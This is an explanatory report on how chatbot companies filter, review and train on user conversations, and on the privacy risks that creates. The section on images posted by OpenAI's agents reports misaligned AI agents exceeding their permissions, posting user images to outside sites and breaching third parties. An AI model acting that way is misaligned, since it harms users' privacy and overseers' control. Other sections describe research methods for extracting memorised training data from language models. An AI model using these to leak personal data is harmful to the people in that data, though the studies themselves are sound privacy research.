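The GDPR's right to erasure works well for user logs, where a company can find a chat and delete it, but a trained model has no separate record of each chat. If a user's chat was in the training data, it slightly changed a very large number of weights, and millions of other examples changed the same weights before and after it. The surest remedy is to return to a checkpoint from before the chat was used and retrain without it, which is expensive to do for one person. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, concludes that the right to object is "largely theoretical" after training.

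The right to erasure applies to a model only if its weights contain personal data. In 2024 Hamburg's regulator argued that language models do not store any. The EDPB rejected this as a general rule, since models can sometimes reproduce parts of their training data. It considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood that a deliberate attack or an ordinary question will reveal personal data about people in the training data is insignificant. If a company can prove this, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, even if the training was unlawful. Otherwise, people can still assert their rights over the personal data the model retains.

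Because removal is so difficult, the EDPB focuses largely on what companies can do before training. They can let people opt out without giving a reason, wait between collecting data and using it so that people have time to object, and honour erasure requests that the law would allow them to refuse. After training, they can let people report replies that contain their data, filter those replies, or train the model further to suppress the information. A filter could stop a chatbot from mentioning Paolo's illness, but it would leave the model's weights unchanged. The EDPB presents all these measures as safeguards that may help a company pass the balancing test, and national regulators decide whether they are enough.

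The EDPB says regulators can also order a company to erase a data set or even the model itself, if this is proportionate and milder measures such as retraining would not be enough. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models it had built with users' photos without properly obtaining their consent.

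## Filtering, human review and leaks of personal data

A company can hardly remove a single chat from a model it has trained, so users depend mostly on what it does with the chat before training. It selects a small part of the conversations its rules allow it to use, tries to remove personal details, and has people read some of what remains.

### From the log to the training set

No large developer publishes its whole procedure, and the order of the steps probably varies. One early step is to draw a sample of user interactions. A plain random sample would contain too many requests from the heaviest users, which is one reason to limit each person's share, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

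Software also removes duplicates, though near copies are harder to find than exact ones. A shop owner might paste the same long instruction in front of 900 product descriptions, which makes 900 different messages. The InstructGPT team looked for prompts that shared a long opening passage, while Meta's team compared prompts by meaning. The same methods catch much of the spam, because a script that sends one advertisement 10,000 times produces near copies.

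Removing duplicates also protects privacy, because models memorise repeated text far more readily. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) gives this as a reason for removing duplicates from the company's pretraining data, which comes mostly from public sources.

Safety filters then flag material such as sexual content involving children or instructions for making weapons. But if a company deleted every conversation that mentions suicide, for example, the next version would learn nothing from users about how people considering suicide write, or which replies made things worse. The company can have specialists review these conversations instead, but then more people read them.

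To de-identify a conversation, a company separates it from the user's account and uses software to mask personal details in the text. On its help page, OpenAI realistically promises only to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data.

Finally, the company selects the conversations that seem most useful. It may look for replies good enough to imitate, or for requests that the current model seldom gets or handles badly. It may also want to drop text that users pasted in from another chatbot, since repeated training on such text can make a model worse.

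Selecting unusual conversations for training increases the risk to privacy. They teach the model more than another question about converting cups to grams, but they are also easier to trace to a person. Removing near-duplicates has a similar side effect, because it reduces the number of common questions and leaves the unusual ones.

### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

OpenAI masks personal details with a program called Privacy Filter. In April 2026 the company released a version that anyone can download, but it uses a fine-tuned version in its own work. The published tests therefore cover a close variant of the filter that OpenAI applies to ChatGPT conversations.

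The filter's model card, a document about its design and testing, lists eight kinds of text that the filter detects (OpenAI, 2026): names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. The first six count only if they relate to a private person, so the filter should not flag a famous scientist's name in a biography.

The filter is a small language model that outputs labels instead of words. It has 33 labels, one for ordinary text and four for each of eight kinds of personal detail. The four labels mark the beginning, middle or end of a detail, or a detail that is only one token long. The model estimates the probability of each label for each token. A second step then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so that the middle of a phone number cannot appear without a beginning. Software can then replace each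 detail with a placeholder.

To build the filter, OpenAI first trained a model with 1.5 billion weights to predict the next word, as it would for a chatbot. Engineers then replaced the part that outputs words and let the model use the text on both sides of each token. That helps with a message like "0161 496 0000 is my mum's landline", where the explanation comes after the number. They trained this model on public and synthetic text. A GPT-5 model added labels to the public text that lacked them, and OpenAI created the synthetic text by inserting made-up details into natural passages.

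Recall is the share of personal details that the filter finds, and precision is the share of what it masks that is personal. On a benchmark called PII-Masking-300k, the filter's recall was 98.0% and its precision 94.0%, counted by token. OpenAI then found that the benchmark's labels were often wrong. Precision rose to 96.8% after OpenAI excluded passages that the filter had masked but that were mistakenly unlabeled in the benchmark. This correction could only improve the filter's results, but it seems fair, since people who checked 100 of the roughly 10,000 changes agreed with all of them.

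With a recall of 98%, the filter would miss about 20,000 of every million personal details. The benchmark also consists of synthetic text, and real chats are messier. OpenAI's stress tests give a better idea of what gets through. Its models wrote short English examples in which a clue, such as "my home landline number", came before the personal detail, came after it, or was missing. The table gives the filter's recall on these examples.

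| Type of detail | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
| Web address | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| Phone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Password or other secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Postal address | 41% | 37% | 21% |

Email addresses have a recognisable form, so the filter found nearly all of them even without a clue in the surrounding text. Postal addresses are much harder to recognise, and the filter missed more than half of them even when the sentence included a clue. Chat messages often lack such clues. When a chatbot asks where to send a complaint form, for example, the user may reply with only an address. The question could still serve as a clue, but only if the company runs the filter on the whole conversation rather than on each message separately.

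Recall also fell to 67% for numbers spelled out as words and 63% for text with odd spacing. In a test across twelve languages, the filter found 96% of the personal details in English but about 72% to 82% in the others. Elsewhere the model card gives 86% for English, apparently on the same 1,181 examples, and does not explain the difference. OpenAI warns that the filter may miss uncommon names and regional naming customs more often, so people whose names were rare in its training data probably get less protection.

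Fine-tuning can close some of these gaps. On invented medical and legal questions, the released filter found 80% of the details that the test counted, and 96% after fine-tuning on a tenth of the available examples. OpenAI's internal version may therefore do much better on ChatGPT conversations than the released one, but the model card includes no results for it.

### A masked message that still identifies its writer

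Even a perfect filter of this kind would leave some people identifiable. Imagine that a user writes:

"My name is Elin Dahl and I'm the only vet on Skarvholm. On 14 March I was operating on the mayor's dog when I realised I was still drunk from the night before. The dog died. Can you help me write to the licensing board? My number is 555 0142."

After masking, the message might read:

"My name is [name] and I'm the only vet on Skarvholm. On [date] I was operating on the mayor's dog when I realised I was still drunk from the night before. The dog died. Can you help me write to the licensing board? My number is [phone]."

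The filter removed the name, date and phone number, but anyone on the island would know who wrote the text. Even if it also masked Skarvholm as a private address, the mayor would still recognise the story. OpenAI designed the filter to preserve context that is not strongly linked to a person, and says the filter is not an anonymisation tool.

A company could have a model rewrite the message more thoroughly, for example as a request from a professional who made a serious mistake while unfit to work. That would protect the vet but make the example much less useful. A letter to a veterinary licensing board has to address the animal, the alcohol and the duty to report, and a model cannot learn to write one from a message that mentions none of them.

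### Human reviewers

People also read some of these messages. Google says that human reviewers, including staff of outside service providers, read a subset of Gemini chats. They judge whether Gemini's replies were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. A reviewer who received the vet's message might give a low rating to a reply that advised her to say nothing, and write one that explained how to report the incident.

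Google does not say how large the subset is or how it picks most of the chats. It does say that specially trained teams review user feedback together with the related conversations, so someone who reports a bad reply can expect a person to read the exchange.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to service providers, so deleting the chat history does not remove the reviewed copies. It keeps these copies for up to three years, with related data such as the user's language, device type and location. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops reviews meant to improve Google's services, but reviewers may still read chats to protect users and the company. Google tells people not to enter confidential information that they would not want a reviewer to see.

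Separating a chat from an account does not make it anonymous if the chat itself contains a name. Such chats seem to have been common at Meta. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) summarises Business Insider's interviews with four contract workers whom the platforms Outlier and Alignerr had recruited to review conversations with Meta's AI. The workers said that users had sent real names, phone numbers, email addresses, selfies and explicit photos, and that unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other companies.

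According to The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*, one worker estimated that nearly 70% of the chats they reviewed contained identifying information. Documents that Business Insider saw also indicated that Meta sometimes supplied background about the user. Entrepreneur's *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies* adds that the personal details included gender and hobbies, and that two of the four workers had seen selfies.

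All of these articles rely on the same few interviews, and the 70% figure is one person's impression of the chats they happened to receive. Meta's reply still supports the main point. The company told Fortune that it limits the personal information contractors see, but that those working on personalisation may access some of it under its privacy policies. That could also explain the high estimate, because tailoring replies to individual users requires chats that contain information about them.

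Contractors had similar access to recordings from voice assistants before chatbots became popular. Smith recalls 2019 reports that Apple's contractors regularly heard sensitive recordings from Siri, and that thousands of people at Amazon and its contractors reviewed and transcribed clips from Alexa. Chatbot reviewers may learn more, since people tell chatbots longer stories.

### How a model memorises training text

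A chat can also leak through the trained model. A model can usually predict the next token from general knowledge, but it can't work out the digits of a phone number that way. If the same number appears often enough after the same words, training adjusts the weights until those digits become the most likely continuation. Researchers call this memorisation, and they call it extraction when someone gets the model to output the memorised text.

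*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test. Researchers take a 100-token passage from the training data, give the model the first 50 tokens, and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

Repetition is the clearest risk factor for memorisation. Stanford AI Lab's *What is verbatim memorization?* concludes that a model needs a fair number of repetitions to memorise a passage word for word. It also finds that better models memorise more, which suggests that improving models will not remove the problem.

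Some apparent memorisation is only good guessing. A model can complete a standard software licence or a common proverb without having stored a particular copy. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) therefore recommends running the same test on comparable text that was not in the training data. If the model reproduces that text just as often, the test has not detected memorisation.

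Most chats occur only once, which is reassuring for the vet. But if she pastes an email with her signature into 40 conversations, her address and phone number appear 40 times, and software that compares whole conversations will not treat those conversations as duplicates. Training on the same data several times also repeats every passage.

### What the extraction studies measured

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether models reproduce training text when nobody is trying to extract it. They used three models whose complete training data is public, so they could check every output against it. When they gave the models the opening of a training document, the longest stretch copied word for word averaged 25 to 32 tokens. With ordinary sentences as prompts, the average fell to between 13 and 18 tokens, about the length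 of a short sentence. At most 3 outputs in 10,000 were complete copies of at least 50 tokens.

With no prompt, the models often copied as much training text as they did in the targeted test. Most of this text appears many times on the web, such as licences, code and templates. Ordinary prompts drew out little training text, and the text copied without a prompt was mostly harmless.

Determined researchers can extract much more from commercial models. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered between 4% and 96% of the first Harry Potter novel, nearly word for word, from four commercial models. But copies and quotations of that book appear all over the internet, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would reproduce a chat that one person typed once. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books* (2025) also cautions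 that successful extraction is not evidence that ordinary users are likely to see the text.

User logs mostly enter a model after pretraining, through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In the most relevant study, *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for data from these later stages. They gave the open model OLMo 2 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it wrote both a question and an answer. Many of these closely matched examples from its fine-tuning data.

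Barbero and colleagues compared meanings as well as wording to find the matches. In one case the model repeated a multiple-choice maths problem with the same numbers and solution but different wrong options. A standard text comparison would not have counted this as memorised. The researchers estimate that such comparisons would have missed at least nine out of ten matches.

A match in meaning can overstate or understate a leak of personal data. If the model reproduces a message with a different phone number, the real number has not leaked. But a retelling of the vet's story could expose her even if every sentence were new. The method also requires control over the markers that separate conversation turns, which companies do not normally give users of closed models such as ChatGPT.

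Standard tests also miss partial memorisation. In *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, Chen and Shokri (2026) describe passages that a model has memorised almost entirely, but where it predicts the wrong token at a few positions. An exact-match test counts these passages as not memorised, and the researchers estimate that it leaves around 90% of partly memorised training data unexamined.

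These studies establish that models can repeat fine-tuning data, but none of them searched a commercial chatbot for its users' conversations. How often a chatbot repeats one user's chat to another remains unknown, and only the companies have both the logs and the models needed to measure it.

### The images that OpenAI's agents posted

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in its research environment had posted images from ChatGPT users on image-hosting sites. It had found 53 cases by then. This is the most concrete recent leak, and it did not involve memorisation. OpenAI reported it in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, a page about its investigation into unauthorised actions by its models.

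*OpenAI models posted user images online in latest security episode* (Mills, 2026) reported that the users whose images were posted had not opted out of training. OpenAI's rules therefore allowed it to train on the data the agents were working with, though the company said that posting it online was "not an appropriate use". According to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026), the vast majority of the training and test data that agents had sent to outside services did not come from users.

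OpenAI had de-identified the data first. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* that the company removes account details before training, and that a version of Privacy Filter then removes names, contact details and account numbers. But the published filter works only on text, so it cannot blur a face or a house number in a photo.

OpenAI declined to say whether the leaked images showed real people or when the agents had posted them, according to *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Three people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that data might still contain personal information after this process, and might leak while a model worked with it.

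OpenAI also said that it could not link the images back to user accounts. This protected users, since someone who found an image would not find an account name with it, but it also meant that OpenAI could not use its account records to warn the people affected. Deleting the original chat would not have removed the de-identified copy.

The links were not publicly listed, which made the images harder to find but not private. OpenAI worked with the hosting companies to remove most of them, and in late September it was still trying to remove the rest. It said the leaks happened before it introduced new safeguards, which include more monitoring and tests of whether data can leave its systems. It was still reviewing past activity, so the count of 53 may rise.

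### Training methods that expose less data

A company can avoid some of these risks by not collecting the text. In federated learning, it sends the current model to users' devices, and each device trains its copy on the text stored there. The device sends back only the changes to the weights. A server averages the changes from many devices, updates the shared model and sends it out again. Because the company never has the text, reviewers cannot read it and agents cannot post it.

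Google uses this method in Gboard, its phone keyboard, to suggest the next word as people type. In *Federated Learning for Mobile Keyboard Prediction* (2018), Hard and colleagues found that training on phones, the more private method, produced a model that predicted words better than one trained on a server. The phones held what people actually typed, which was more suitable for training than the text available to the server.

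Changes to the weights can still reveal something about the text behind them, and the finished model can still memorise it. Differential privacy addresses this by limiting how much any one person's data can affect the result. Take two data sets, *D* and *D′*, that differ only in whether they include the vet's messages. A training method *M* is differentially private if, for every set of possible results *S*,

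P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ e^ε × P(*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*) + δ.

Including her messages can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance, δ. That factor is about 2 if ε is 0.7 and about 7.4 if ε is 2, so a smaller ε gives more protection. To enforce this limit, the training program caps the influence of each person's data on an update and then adds random noise. The noise is large enough to hide one person's contribution, but the model can still learn patterns that thousands of people share.

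The model becomes less accurate because the noise also hides patterns that only a few people share. A model trained this way would learn little from the vet's story, and little about any problem that only a handful of vets ask about. The loss of accuracy can be large when a company applies the method to all of a model's training. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a language model with a billion weights, trained from scratch with ε of at most 2. Google found no detectable memorisation in the 50-token test, but judged the model about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covered individual sequences of 1,024 tokens rather than everything one person had written.

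Gboard combines federated learning with differential privacy. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that all of the keyboard's neural next-word models had differential privacy guarantees by then, and that Google would require them for future ones. A next-word model is small enough to train on a phone, but the models behind ChatGPT or Gemini are far too large, and their users' messages are already on the company's servers.

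For a chatbot, it is more practical to pretrain the model normally and use differential privacy only when fine-tuning it on user logs. Performance can then drop much less. In *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021), Yu, Naik and colleagues tested private fine-tuning on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 90.2% to 87.8% with ε at 6.7, which is a fairly weak privacy guarantee. A chatbot's performance might drop more, because writing a good reply is harder than choosing among three labels.

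## Reading approval and dissatisfaction from user behaviour

After filtering conversations, a company usually needs some sign of how good each reply was before it can train on them. Software pairs each reply with what followed it, such as a rating, another message or nothing. A person or a classifier, often a language model, then turns that reaction into a label.

Suppose a hiker asks for a packing list for a week in the mountains, gets 60 items and writes, "I have to carry all this." The company can simply treat the message as negative feedback and train the model to produce such lists less often. It can also use the content of the message and train the model on a shorter list. Either way, it first has to recognise the message as a complaint.

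### Explicit feedback

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down arrives within seconds and applies to a particular reply, but few users give one. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied nine weeks of logs from a coding chat that Google's developers use internally. The 372 developers in the sample rated about 200 of some 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. A thumbs-down also doesn't show whether the reply was wrong, too long or rude. Emoji offer more choices, but a heart, like the Love reactions that Meta used, may express affection for a character more than approval of an answer.

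In a side-by-side choice, the user picks the better of two replies. This makes strict and generous raters easier to compare, since both have to choose between the same two texts. The company can collect as many choices as it likes, but each request interrupts the user, and users still can't reward accuracy they can't check.

### Implicit feedback

Users react in their next message far more often than they click a feedback button. Nam and colleagues used a language model to label the tone of each message that followed a reply. It labelled about 7% of turns negative and about 1% positive. When two of the researchers checked a sample, the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. At first, the model labelled many pasted error messages as angry, so the team had to separate what developers wrote from what they pasted.

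Most complaints are fairly calm. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents from developers who had agreed to publish them. In the Claude Code sessions, developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts.

| Signal | What it measures | How common it is | When it arrives | How it can mislead |
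|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs or emoji | Opinion of one reply | Thumbs on 0.6% of turns in Google's coding chat | Within seconds | Few people rate, and they rarely give a reason |
| Side-by-side choice | Preference between two replies | As common as the company makes it | Within seconds | A fluent wrong answer can win |
| Thanks or praise | Approval of the last reply | About 1% of turns in Google's coding chat | Next message | Some people thank a chatbot out of habit |
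| Rephrasing or correction | What the reply lacked | After about 46% of prompts in SWE-chat | Next message | The user may be wrong or want something new |
| Copying | Intention to use the reply | Varies by product | Seconds or minutes | The user may paste it elsewhere to check it |
| Accepted or reverted edits | Whether the work was usable | Varies by product | Seconds to days | People accept work they haven't read |
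| Abandonment | That the user stopped | Every conversation ends | After a waiting period | Satisfied users leave too |
| Return the next day | Value of the whole product | Varies by product | A day or more | People return for many reasons, none tied to one reply |

The slower signals are hard to trace to a particular reply. In Google's data, developers whose messages were more positive were slightly more likely to use the chat again in the following four weeks (correlation 0.15). Long conversations aren't a reliable sign of success either. Those with negative sentiment averaged about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones. *BoRP* (2026) also notes that long sessions can reflect immersion or confusion, and adds that retention data arrives too late to guide rapid updates. It proposes estimating satisfaction from the internal states of a language model that processes the conversation.

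### The WildChat and LMSYS study

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) is the most detailed test of implicit feedback as training data. It uses two public collections of conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat users got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing their chats, and mostly wanted help with everyday tasks. LMSYS-Chat-1M users came through Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing models, so many of them were testing the models.

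The researchers labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations as containing positive feedback, no feedback or one of four kinds of negative feedback. A hiker unhappy with a packing list, for example, could rephrase the request, object to the list without explaining how to fix it, ask for a list totalling under ten kilos, or ask for a detail the list had left out.

Feedback appeared in 43 of 74 second messages in LMSYS and 30 of 34 in WildChat, and was even more common late in long conversations. Nearly all of it was negative. These rates don't apply to chatbot use in general, because the LMSYS conversations came from a set in which earlier researchers had already found feedback, and all 34 WildChat conversations had continued past the first reply.

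To label more conversations, Liu and colleagues prompted GPT-4o-mini with examples. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback. It did better on short extracts, where it found 69% of the messages with feedback and flagged none incorrectly.

The team then trained two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B, in several ways. One method only encouraged replies that users had praised and discouraged those they had complained about. In three other methods, the small models learned to imitate new replies that GPT-4o-mini wrote, using 20,000 conversations for each method. The first of these used randomly chosen prompts. The second used prompts that had led to a complaint, but GPT-4o-mini did not see the complaint. In the third, GPT-4o-mini read the complaint before writing the new reply.

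GPT-4 graded the results on two benchmarks. MTBench has 80 short questions that people wrote to test models, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. The table gives the scores for training on WildChat data.

| Training | MTBench, Vicuna | MTBench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Polarity only | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
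| New replies, random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New replies, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New replies, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Comparing the last two rows shows the effect of what users wrote, because both used the same prompts and the same model to write the replies. The content of the complaints helped both models on MTBench but hurt both on WildBench, where Vicuna ended up worse than before training. With LMSYS data, it again hurt both models on WildBench, but on MTBench it helped Vicuna and made no difference to Mistral.

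Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests clearly state what the user wants, so a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the requests less closely. For example, if the model has learned from our hiker to keep lists short, it may shorten a list for someone who asked for every item. Errors by the automatic labeller could also have contributed, since it probably mistook some ordinary follow-up questions for complaints.

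They call the signal noisy partly because of these mixed results and partly because of what users praised. In both collections, prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than random ones. Some users praised a model for answering a request it should have refused. People also want different things, and a complaint may be about an earlier reply, not the latest one.

### A reply to the study

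Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They asked two models to improve replies from real conversations, with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of replies that fixed the user's problem from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

Yet when another model compared the two versions, it often preferred the wrong one. When only the version written with feedback had fixed the problem, the judge chose that version 34% of the time for the larger model and 54% for the smaller. If automated judges overlook such fixes, the benchmarks they grade may understate how much feedback helps.

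This objection is reasonable, but it doesn't refute the WildBench result. A model that has read a complaint should be better at addressing it, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model to see whether the benefit carried over to other users. Their measure of success on real conversations agreed poorly with human judgement. It agreed well in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors themselves, and feedback helped there too.

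They first removed feedback that reflected only personal taste, such as a user's objection that the pasta recipe they had asked for should be vegan. Only about 48% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. A company that trains on the rest risks applying one person's preferences to all its users.

### How frequent raters can reverse a ranking

Even perfectly labelled feedback can favour the wrong reply if the people who give it differ from those who don't. Suppose a company tests two replies to a question about descaling a kettle. Reply A gives three steps, and reply B adds a page about the chemistry of limescale. The company shows each reply to 100,000 people, of whom 90,000 rarely rate anything and 10,000 are enthusiasts who rate 20 times as often.

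| Group | Share who rate | Ratings per reply | Like A | Like B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90,000 occasional raters | 0.2% | 180 | 80% | 60% |
| 10,000 frequent raters | 4% | 400 | 40% | 80% |

Among all users, 76,000 like A and 62,000 like B. But A gets 144 + 160 = 304 thumbs-up out of 580 ratings, or 52%, while B gets 108 + 320 = 428, or 74%. The company would therefore train its next model to add the chemistry, and collecting ten times as many ratings would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer.

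If the company knows how often each group rates, it can correct the result by weighting the ratings. Each rating from an occasional rater stands for 500 people and each from a frequent rater for 25, so A's total becomes 144 × 500 + 160 × 25 = 76,000, which is the true figure. This works only if the people who rate have the same tastes as the rest of their group. The company can't check that from the ratings alone, because the rest of the group didn't leave any.

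### Refusals and unclear prompts

Users tend to mark down refusals, including some that are better than the alternative. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) analysed nearly 50,000 side-by-side votes on Chatbot Arena. Ordinary replies won 36% of their comparisons, refusals for technical reasons 16%, and refusals on ethical grounds 8%. Voters penalised refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive or the refusal was detailed.

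*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared refusals with false answers in an experiment with 599 people. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then false ones, then refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Training a model on such ratings would teach it to guess rather than refuse.

Refusals affect implicit signals too. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) compared cases in WildChat and LMSYS where the same model refused a prompt on one occasion and answered a nearly identical one on another. This gave 13 reasonably precise estimates for different models and groups of conversations. In seven, a refusal made the user 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. One estimate pointed towards more messages after a refusal, which Kireyev attributes to persistent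 users trying again.

Refusals were too rare to explain much of the negative feedback. Liu and colleagues found them in fewer than 3% of replies, and the rate did not differ meaningfully between replies that drew complaints and others. Poor prompts may explain more of it. In LMSYS, prompts that led to complaints were vaguer and less well constructed than random ones, though WildChat showed no such difference. If someone types "make it better" without attaching the text, a thumbs-down on the reply is weak evidence about how well the model writes.

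### What silence means

Most chatbot users leave without giving an opinion. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 WildChat conversations, 63% of which contained only one user message. The model flagged about 63,000 conversations as having gone wrong in some way. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, the failure was clearly visible in only 12%, and the rest were mixed.

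Those figures depend on a model's judgement of what counts as failure, and they include people who asked only one question and so sent no later message that could contain a complaint. In longer conversations, the share of failures that were invisible fell to 50%. That is still too high to treat silence as approval, but it would be just as unsafe to treat silence as disapproval, because someone who gets the right oven temperature has no reason to write back.

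Even when users write back, their dissatisfaction can be hard to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) tested detection methods on 824 messages from ChatGPT conversations in which the users had marked unsatisfactory replies. About 18% of the messages followed such a reply, so guessing would score about 18% on average precision. The best methods reached only 33%. Some misclassified an ordinary change of subject as dissatisfaction. Comparing a message with the user's previous one often helped, as when someone who had asked for an Instagram bio next wrote only "SHORTER".

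Earlier results looked better partly because users were told to explain what was wrong. *When Life Gives You Lemons, Make Cherryade* (2022) reports that, on such data, including the next message raised accuracy at detecting satisfaction from about 75% to 95%. When users were free to say nothing, the gain was much smaller, from about 65 to 71 on a related score.

### Judging long agent tasks

Coding agents produce more evidence of user approval or dissatisfaction than chatbots because users can run, edit or discard their work. Baumann and colleagues found that 59% of agent-written code ended up in commits, the saved versions of a project. Developers who left virtually all the coding to the agent kept more of its code than those who wrote some themselves, but their commits introduced about three times as many security vulnerabilities per line. They may have kept more code partly because they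 checked it less.

A language model also rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and the average was 73. But the data may lack sessions that developers abandoned. If these made up 20% of the total and scored zero, the average would fall to 59.

Other sessions contain little evidence for a classifier to use. For *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) collected 4,782 agent sessions from JetBrains programming tools, and only a third had three or more user messages. *SWE-Together* (2026), which turns recorded sessions into test tasks, notes that a raw session may lack an identifiable goal or an observable outcome.

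Asking users whether they were satisfied doesn't solve this problem. *GAUGE* (2026) found that people's ratings of satisfaction, helpfulness and willingness to return were all almost unrelated to whether agents had completed their tasks, with correlations no stronger than 0.17. A company can check the results of some tasks directly, such as making a booking or writing a program that has to pass tests, and use ratings to learn how users felt about the service.

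## Training a new version on user interactions

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a two-minute wedding toast. The chatbot writes 600 words, which would take more than four minutes to read aloud, and the user replies, "Way too long." The company can train its next version on this exchange in three ways. It can keep only the request and have the new model write its own toasts during training. It can train the new model to imitate the logged toast. Or it can treat the toast as a reply the user disliked and train the new model to make similar replies less likely.

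### Requests, examples and judgements

Keeping only the user's prompt is the most cautious choice, because the company decides for itself what a good answer is. Meta does this for its AI characters. Nie and colleagues had a model write several new replies to each logged prompt, scored them with a reward model, and kept the best one if its score passed a threshold. They then trained the character model to imitate the replies they kept. Meta deployed only versions with 70 billion weights, which are more efficient to run, but trained them partly on replies from models with 405 billion.

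The team also wanted difficult prompts for reinforcement learning, but a low average score was a poor sign of difficulty. Longer conversations generally scored lower, so choosing prompts by average score made role-play and romantic chats four times as common as they should have been. The team instead chose the prompts where the scores of the model's replies varied most.

A prompt from the middle of a conversation also contains the old model's earlier replies, and a model in training tends to copy their style. In one experiment, Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, so emojis could not earn a higher reward. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team now also cleans up the conversation history in its training prompts.

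Training a model to imitate logged replies is simple but risky. Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on replies from logged ChatGPT conversations. Its score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general requests, fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its score on following precise instructions fell from 81.9 to 73.2. It also got worse at maths, coding, creative writing and general knowledge. This is unsurprising, since some of the replies came from the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, and other researchers had selected conversations in which users asked for corrections or expressed dissatisfaction. A company would choose better examples, but its logs come from the version it is trying to improve, and repeatedly training a model to imitate its own replies causes other problems.

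To train on users' judgements, a company can build a reward model from ratings, train the chatbot directly on single ratings, or use what users write after a response.

### Meta's reward model for Love reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed public test of a reward model built on users' ratings. The test involved Meta AI, Meta's general assistant, whose users can press on a reply and choose a heart, or "Love," reaction. Only about 0.1% of replies received one.

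Han and colleagues chose this signal partly because it correlated with continued use. If the share of replies that a new user Loved on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in thumbs-up was associated with 5% higher odds, and in thumbs-down with 7% lower odds. The analysis controlled for some differences in first-day activity, but it can't show that lovable replies cause people to keep using the assistant. Enthusiastic people may both Love more replies and use the assistant for longer.

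The team trained a model with 8 billion weights to estimate the probability *p* that a reply would get a Love reaction, given the reply, the prompt and up to ten earlier turns. For a Loved reply, the training loss was −log *p*, and for any other reply it was −log(1 − *p*). Training reduces the loss, so it raises *p* for replies like the ones users Loved and lowers it for the rest.

In an ordinary sample of a million replies, only about 1,000 would be Loved. The team therefore raised the share of Loved replies to 10% of a million training examples, which gave the model 100,000 to learn from. This changes what its scores mean. In real traffic, the odds of a Love reaction are 1 to 999. In the training data they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If the team sampled Loved and other replies at random, a score *s* can be converted back with

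true odds = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] / 111.

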